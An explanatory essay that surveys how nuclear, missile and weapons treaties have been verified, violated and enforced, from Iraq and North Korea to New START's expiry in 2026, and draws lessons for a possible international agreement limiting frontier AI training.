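The first major violation took place in undeclared facilities and did not depend on measurement error. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and correctly found that none was missing. In practice they saw only what Iraq had declared, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for bombs in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere.

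One of Iraq's methods used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used and most experts considered obsolete. Western intelligence agencies also missed most of the programme. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had warned that inspectors would overlook a factory that worked on an unfamiliar principle, and a factory that worked on a forgotten one proved almost as hard to detect.

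After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched uranium out of the inspected fuel and make a single bomb before the inspectors could respond. The Gulf War interrupted this plan.

Iraq lost the war, and in April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers to search the country. A defector told Western officials about the calutrons. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September the inspectors found documents describing the weapons programme, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days to get the papers back. Over the next few years the inspectors dismantled what remained of the programme.

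In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. The IAEA had missed that programme when it saw only declared sites, but its 2003 finding, made when it could search widely, was correct. By then Iraq had lied so often that an accurate report did not convince the governments that wanted to invade.

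### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq by looking for activities that governments had not declared. In 1992 it asked governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Ehinger and Johnson note that the earlier rule required notice only six months before a plant began operating.

The larger change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access. A government that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces for dust, because a few microscopic particles can reveal that somebody has enriched uranium or separated plutonium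 nearby.

These powers would have let inspectors ask to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha. They would have helped less with a secret factory in the desert, since inspectors would first have needed a reason to look there. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would discover every undeclared activity.

The IAEA reports that the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, was in force in 136 countries by about 2021. According to figures from Hiroshima for Peace published in 2023, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. It was still checking for undeclared activities in another 60. For 45 countries without the protocol, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

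### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed accepting inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990.

IAEA inspectors took samples to test North Korea's declaration. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel. The inspectors therefore knew within months that the declaration was false, but they could not tell how much plutonium North Korea was hiding. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

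In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the missing separations. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the NPT. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, which was an achievement, but the agreement postponed the inspections that might have accounted for the missing plutonium. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a separate, secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

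North Korea is probably the treaty's worst failure, and the main problem was the response rather than detection. Other governments had 14 years between the first contradictory samples and the first nuclear test, but they could not agree on a response that would make North Korea stop.

### Libya and the first discoveries in Iran

Libya joined the treaty in 1975 and later bought a bomb design and centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence agencies uncovered the purchases, which IAEA inspectors had missed, and in October 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced the programme and let inspectors in. Libya was still far from a bomb, and much of the equipment was in boxes.

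Khan's network also supplied Iran. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz. Inspectors then found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years, and the IAEA's board formally declared a violation in 2005. In 2009 Western leaders exposed another enrichment plant, which Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon until the end of 2003, but Iran denies ever seeking one.

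### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

After years of sanctions, Iran reached an agreement in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched material and remove about two thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits would increase the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb, known as the breakout time, from two or three months to about a year.

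The agreement also let inspectors monitor uranium production and centrifuge manufacturing, so that Iran could not easily equip a secret plant. If Iran objected to an inspection of a suspected site, a procedure was supposed to settle the dispute within 24 days.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them openly. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent typical of weapons.

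Iran announced these violations, and inspectors measured the results. But the IAEA was also investigating uranium traces at several undeclared sites, and Iran never gave it a satisfactory explanation. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in violation again. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

### What inspectors know about Iran at the end of 2026

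Before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA has since been unable to check where this uranium is or what condition it is in. In a report of 13 November 2026, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some.

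The IAEA stopped its inspections when the strikes began. At the end of June, after the strikes had ended, it decided to withdraw its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation in July. An agreement in September 2025 to resume inspections collapsed within months, and a second war began in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that they were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and that its exact location is still unconfirmed.

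The IAEA's rules require its board to report violations to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) describes how the board postponed reporting Iran three times before voting to do so on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after declaring it in violation. Britain, France and Germany had already restored older UN sanctions in 2025, using a clause in the 2015 agreement that kept Russia and China from vetoing the move. But The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'* calls new UN measures unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, could block them.

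Iran says it cannot safely admit inspectors while the United States and Israel are threatening to attack. Russia and China support this position. The excuse is convenient, since Iran was failing to explain the undeclared sites years before anyone bombed it. But Iran also has a real security concern, which is an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off, because accurate information about the location of its uranium could help somebody destroy it. The United States has also offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy.

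Iran may now leave the treaty. In late November, the head of its parliament's security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready, but the foreign ministry said the leadership had made no decision, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

### South Africa and the countries that stopped

Most NPT members have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and several countries have given up their weapons or abandoned programmes to build them. South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them all. It had six complete weapons when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. It joined the NPT in 1991 and admitted in 1993 that it had built the bombs.

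In South Africa, as in North Korea, inspectors had to decide whether a new member's first declaration accounted for everything it had produced. They compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained. The first totals did not agree perfectly, and South Africa had destroyed many of the documents about the weapons. But it gave inspectors the records it still had, let them interview staff and allowed them to visit any site they asked to see. The IAEA found no sign that South Africa was hiding anything. The government's cooperation made it possible to resolve the kind of doubts that led to a crisis in North Korea.

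Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the treaty as countries without nuclear weapons and sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after ending their rival nuclear programmes.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has left. This is impressive, though the wording favors the treaty, since North Korea separated its first plutonium after joining but before accepting inspections.

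### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

Countries that don't want nuclear weapons have little to lose by joining the NPT, so members might have behaved the same way without it. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the treaty's effect from this selection effect. They used each country's record of joining or refusing other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, then compared countries with similar estimates. Those that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than those that had not.

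Inspections and reporting under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may make cheating riskier by giving members better information about each other. The treaty may also work through domestic politics, for instance if a government's critics can cite its commitments to oppose a weapons programme.

The method corrects for selection better than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but only partly, because a country's general attitude to treaties may not match its interest in nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* expresses doubt that statistics can isolate the treaty's effect, and notes that existing studies have conflicting results. Few countries have stayed outside the treaty and even fewer have sought weapons, so a handful of cases can change the result. The treaty may also restrain countries that never joined, because its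 members limit what nuclear equipment they export, and a comparison of members and non-members would miss that effect.

The study is evidence that the treaty does some good, but it does not show that the treaty can stop a government that badly wants a bomb.

### Two ways of counting violators

The IAEA's board has formally found six countries in violation of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's new government reported in 1992 that the previous regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. The board ruled against Syria in 2011 over a building that was very probably a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007.

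The treaty has had about 186 members without recognised nuclear weapons, so these six are about 3 percent of them. But most of the 186 lacked the motive or the means to build a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of how well the treaty restrains a country that has both.

A better comparison group is countries that seriously considered nuclear weapons and had at least some of the necessary technology. Historians disagree about which countries belong in this group. A plausible list has 22: the six violators, plus Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Three of these, South Korea, Taiwan and Yugoslavia, worked towards weapons after ratifying the treaty, although the board never formally found them in violation.

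| Comparison group | Six formal violators | Nine, including South Korea, Taiwan and Yugoslavia |
|---|---|---|
| All members without recognised nuclear weapons (about 186) | 3% | 5% |
| Countries that seriously considered weapons (22) | 27% | 41% |

The percentages in the second row are only rough. Historians know about some countries' interest in the bomb only because those countries cheated, while others may have dropped the idea before leaving any record, which makes the percentages too high. But Sweden, South Africa and several others had given up their programmes before they joined the treaty, so they had little temptation to cheat as members. Leaving them out would raise the percentages, as would counting any undiscovered violations.

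The second row is more relevant because an agreement to limit frontier AI would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, which have the motive and the means to break it. Neither country has accepted full nuclear safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five nuclear powers have voluntary agreements that cover only selected facilities, and they can withdraw material from inspection.

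## American and Russian missile treaties

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty, and from 1988 they sent officers to count missiles on each other's bases, although they never opened their weapons plants to the IAEA. These treaties are the best evidence that hostile governments can verify limits on weapons they consider vital. An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests failed partly because the two governments could not agree on a few inspections a year.

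### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, seismographs could detect an underground nuclear explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to be certain. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Kennedy administration asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

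Suppose 50 tremors a year look suspicious and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors to visit at random, three visits have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits have a 55 percent chance. With only one secret test, the chances fall to 6 and 14 percent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they still could not be certain of finding a test. Kennedy could not calculate whether a 28 percent risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or whether missing one small test would matter.

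The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and inspections could be used for spying. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal and banned only the kinds of test that each side could detect from a distance.

American opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that a cheating country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but digging the cavity in secret would have been difficult. Daley expects similar arguments over limits on AI training. Engineers can estimate the odds of detecting a secret training run, but governments would have to decide what odds are good enough, how large a run they must be able to detect, and how quickly.

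### Counting what satellites could see

The first missile agreements, signed in 1972, avoided the problem of visits by not requiring inspections. One, part of SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against such missiles. Each government checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known as national technical means.

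Negotiators limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Silos are easy to count because they take a long time to build and cannot move. But satellites can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, so the 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries later added thousands of them.

Both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from deliberate concealment that would make verification harder. This gave spy satellites a legal role in checking the treaties. Later missile treaties repeated the ban on interference. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, find such clauses only in treaties between two countries, so an AI treaty with many members would need to be the first of its kind to include one.

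### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty let each country defend two sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A country that could defend all its territory might feel safe to attack first, and its rival would probably respond by building more missiles. A nationwide defence would need enormous radars, which take years to build. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be less useful for directing a defence of the interior.

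In the summer of 1983, an American satellite photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. A Soviet minister later compared the building to an Egyptian pyramid. Construction had begun in about 1979, so American intelligence had taken around four years to notice it.

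In January 1984, President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. They also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. This complaint had some merit because those radars were outside American territory, but the United States said it was only modernising sites that the treaty had accepted.

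In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit the Krasnoyarsk radar and then stopped building it. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it. The Soviet military had probably wanted to fill a gap in its early-warning network without the expense of building in the far north, rather than to defend the whole country.

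The Soviet Union's dismantling of its radar near Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, is one of the few cases in which a violator gave up what it had built. The United States had refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty more than an unfinished radar. This pressure would have been much weaker against a government that did not want another agreement.

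### Inspectors at the factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By the deadline in 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty was the first between the two countries to include intrusive monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

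The two governments first gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned to confirm that the sites had stopped handling them. A complete ban made violations easy to recognise, as with uranium mines under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. After 1991, finding a single Soviet SS-20, the missile that had most worried Western Europe, would have proved a violation.

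Each country could also make short-notice visits to sites on the lists. The quota was 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. By June 1994 each side had made 105 of these visits, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), which was the full number the quotas allowed by then. Unlike a country that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country using its annual quota is not accusing anyone of cheating.

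In the most unusual measure, each country kept a permanent watch on one factory in the other. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Both teams could watch the gates at all hours and patrol the perimeter, but could not go in.

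The Votkinsk plant needed watching because it still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the first stage of the SS-25 looked like that of the banned SS-20, and that both left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. However, the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, while the SS-20's was 2.87 metres. The inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it to find the dimensions of the missile inside. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year to look inside.

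In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to how the scanner worked and sent some missiles out of the plant unscanned. The two sides agreed on new procedures, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the scanner was in use by the end of March. Soviet officials had a legitimate interest in hiding the design of a permitted missile, and the Americans needed only enough detail to identify it. The scanner was a practical answer to the trade-off between transparency and security, but it depended on having a simple physical difference to measure, whereas permitted and forbidden AI training runs may use identical chips.

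The INF Treaty allowed inspectors to visit only listed sites. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them before signing the treaty and had not mentioned them in the negotiations. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Inspectors had not found the missiles, which became known only after the East German regime collapsed.

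The INF inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START replaced that treaty in February 2011. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Instead of keeping permanent inspectors at factories, the two governments exchanged full data twice a year, gave each missile and bomber its own identifying number, and notified each other when a missile moved between sites or left a factory.

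Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight covering only weapons that were not deployed. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then opened its nose and showed the inspectors the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. If the hosts said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

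Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten. One random check would have a 10 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile. Ten checks in a year would have a 65 percent chance, and thirty over three years a 96 percent chance. A few inspections could therefore make large-scale cheating risky, provided the hosts could not fix a missile after learning that the inspectors had chosen it, so the treaty restricted movements at a base soon after the inspectors named it.

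The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Nine years at the full rate would have been 324 inspections, so both sides used almost all of their quotas, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

These treaties had advantages that an AI agreement might lack. Long-range missiles are large and have almost no civilian use. Daley notes that some of the treaties also relied on both sides accepting rough equality, which is harder for a government that thinks a short lead in AI could become permanent.

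### The 9M729 missile

Russia found a way to violate the INF Treaty after inspections had ended. The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, and it let both countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. According to a 2018 statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to disguise a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. It flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, as if it were meant for a ship. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Either type of test could look legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range.

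Russia began the tests in 2008. An American official later told Congress that the United States had seen them from the start, but only gradually learned that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration told members of Congress about its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. This is possible, but the intelligence agencies also needed several tests to understand what they were seeing.

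For years Russia denied the violation and demanded more evidence. After the United States published the missile's designation, 9M729, in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was less than 480 km. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. NATO officials did not attend, and the United States pointed out that looking at a canister cannot establish a missile's range.

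Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways. It said that American target missiles, used to test missile defences, flew to banned ranges, and that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. It also said that the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same type of launcher does on ships. The United States answered that the targets were not weapons, that drones were not missiles, and that the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment needed to fire Tomahawks.

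Russia's strongest complaint was about the American launchers in Romania. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same type. The test was legal by then and does not prove that the launchers in Romania could have fired such a missile, but Russia could reasonably want to inspect them. Russia's complaints would not excuse building a missile in secret.

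The American government never published the intelligence behind its accusation, so outsiders had to choose between two governments' claims. Better evidence came in October 2025, when Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If they are right, Russia's account of the missile's range was false.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
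|---|---|---|
| Start of the breach | About 1979 | 2008 |
| Detection | Summer 1983, after about 4 years | By late 2011, after about 3 years |
| Public accusation | January 1984, about 6 months after detection | July 2014, nearly 3 years after detection |
| Outcome | Soviet admission in October 1989, about 10 years after the breach began | American withdrawal in August 2019, about 11 years after the breach began |

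Detection took years in both cases. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished in 1989, but Russia had begun to deploy the 9M729 by the end of 2016. The INF Treaty's dispute commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress. The United States then imposed economic measures and began research on a similar missile, but Russia kept the 9M729.

### How the treaties ended

Most of these limits ended because a government left or a treaty expired. The ABM and INF treaties had much the same withdrawal clause as the NPT, but required six months' notice instead of three. President George W. Bush used this clause to leave the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea, not because of a Russian violation. President Trump used the INF Treaty's clause in 2019, citing Russia's 9M729 missile and China, which had never joined the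 treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned.

Both withdrawals were lawful, but withdrawing can matter as much as a violation to a rival that has relied on the limit. Russia responded to the first by abandoning START II, an agreement to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles. An AI agreement would face the same problem. A country with enough chips could finish a large training run within a month of its withdrawal taking effect, so its rivals would get most of their warning from a six-month notice period. However, the country could use those months to collect more chips.

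Russia openly stopped complying with New START's verification rules without withdrawing from the treaty. In 2022 it refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were helping Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal but not suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia stopped sending the required data, and the United States then withheld its own. Both said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

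The two countries could still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but neither could look inside the other's missiles to count warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspections would have made this easier for American officials to check.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage and says the two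 larger nuclear powers should cut their weapons first.

Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. Either country could exceed them fairly quickly by putting stored warheads on existing missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could do so faster than the United States.

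The United States and Russia agreed in February that arms talks needed to start soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Their declaration did not mention negotiations on a new arms treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

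## How often states comply, and what makes cheating hard to find

Nobody keeps a complete record of how often governments break weapons treaties. The table compares eight of the best-documented covert violations. Each delay runs from the start of the breach or the date the government took on the obligation, whichever came later.

| Violation | What the treaty limited | Who inspected | How others found out | Delay | What followed |
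|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | Biological weapons | Nobody | A senior scientist defected | 14 years | Admission in 1992, no sanctions |
| Iraq, 1980s | Nuclear weapons | IAEA, at declared sites | Defeat in war let inspectors search, and a defector talked | About 10 years | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Iran, before 2003 | Nuclear weapons | IAEA, at declared sites | An opposition group revealed a site | About 18 years | Sanctions, the 2015 agreement, later war |
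| Libya | Nuclear weapons | IAEA, at declared sites | American and British intelligence | About 6 years | Libya gave up the programme |
| North Korea, plutonium | Nuclear weapons | IAEA, at declared sites | Samples contradicted its declaration | Months | Withdrawal, then a nuclear test |
| Syria | Chemical weapons | OPCW | Inspectors found gaps in its declaration | Under a year | More attacks, loss of voting rights |
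| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar | Missile defences | Nobody | Satellite photographs | About 4 years | The Soviet Union dismantled it |
| Russia, 9M729 | Medium-range missiles | Nobody after 2001 | American intelligence | About 3 years | The United States left the treaty |

Inspectors made the two fastest discoveries, in North Korea and Syria, by checking a new member's first declaration against samples and records. They did not catch a government taking material from a declared site in any of the eight cases. That may be because inspections work, since a government that wants to cheat will do so where it doesn't expect inspectors. Outside the declared sites, detection depended mostly on defectors, exiles, spies and satellites.

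Finding a violation early did not guarantee that the state would correct it. North Korea's violation was among the quickest to be found, yet the country still ended up with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, by contrast, tore down a radar that had stood for years.

### Whether treaties change what states do

These cases are notorious partly because they are unusual. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally keep their treaties. Governments choose which treaties to sign and negotiate the terms, so the terms tend to suit them. Once officials have built routines around a rule, following it is easier than reconsidering it every year. Chayes and Chayes blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a country's behaviour, so they recommended help, reporting and talks over punishment.

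Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. They called a treaty deep if it makes governments behave very differently from how they would without it. In a deep treaty, each side gives up more and so gains more by cheating. If cheating is worth 5 to a government and the others have an even chance of noticing, a penalty of 10 is enough to deter it. If a deeper treaty raises the value of cheating to 20, the penalty must rise to 40.

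An AI treaty could easily achieve perfect compliance by setting its training threshold at ten times the size of any planned run. The 1972 missile agreement was somewhat like this because it did not limit the number of warheads.

The weapons cases support both sides. Russia and the United States destroyed their chemical weapons late because the work was slow and expensive, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and a fine would not have sped it up much. Biopreparat was a deliberate violation by a technically capable government, and technical assistance would not have stopped it.

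Statistical studies have not settled how much of the good record comes from selection, the problem Fuhrmann and Lupu faced with the NPT. Von Stein argued in 2005 that treaties mainly screen out governments that would not comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. This is logically correct, so evidence of screening does not prove that a treaty is useless.

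For military agreements, fear of the other side's response may matter more than the law. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. They add that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most countries have given up chemical weapons, they note, but nuclear weapons, which do more harm, are too useful to their owners. Frontier AI looks much more like the nuclear case, so a treaty that stopped its development would demand more of states than ordinary treaties do, and the average compliance rate of ordinary treaties would be a poor guide to it.

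### The 2022 review of treaty effects

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. According to an account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Their statistical analysis used the 82 better studies.

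Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or the sea. In those five fields, they compared four features that negotiators can include in a treaty. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's institutions, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

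This result fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, but it is weak evidence about an AI treaty. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the American and Russian missile treaties, which had some of the most intrusive inspections ever. "Oversight" in a human rights treaty may be a committee that reads reports written by the governments it oversees, which is very different from inspectors measuring a railcar at Votkinsk. Governments may also accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

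Some of the gap between trade and security could reflect the amount of data available in each field. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. For an effect of a given size, a study with four times as much data will typically have twice the Z-statistic. Trade researchers often have records for thousands of pairs of countries, while those who study weapons treaties have a few dozen relevant governments.

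The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties. The studies' evidence that enforcement works may therefore not show that sanctions work.

Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated by more countries tended to do less, perhaps because the drafters weakened them until everyone could agree. They also found larger effects in studies that measured from a treaty's signing than in those that measured from its entry into force. The researchers suggest that the negotiations themselves change behaviour, though governments might also sign when they were about to change anyway.

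### Violations that nobody has counted

Counts of violations include only the violations that were discovered. Suppose 100 countries join each of two treaties, and ten of them cheat on each. The first treaty has good inspectors, who catch eight of the cheats, while the second has no inspectors, and only one cheat is discovered. The recorded violation rate will be 8 percent for the first treaty and 1 percent for the second, so the weaker treaty will look better. In 1988, a list of proven violations of the Biological Weapons Convention would have omitted Biopreparat.

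Slow discovery has a similar effect. If a new violation begins every two years and each stays hidden for ten, five undiscovered violations are under way at any time. Some violations are also more likely to be discovered than others. The eight cases in the table include governments that lost a war, fell from power, suffered defections or built something large outdoors. A stable government that did its forbidden work indoors with a small, loyal staff would be less likely to appear in the table, and a secret AI project could be run that way.

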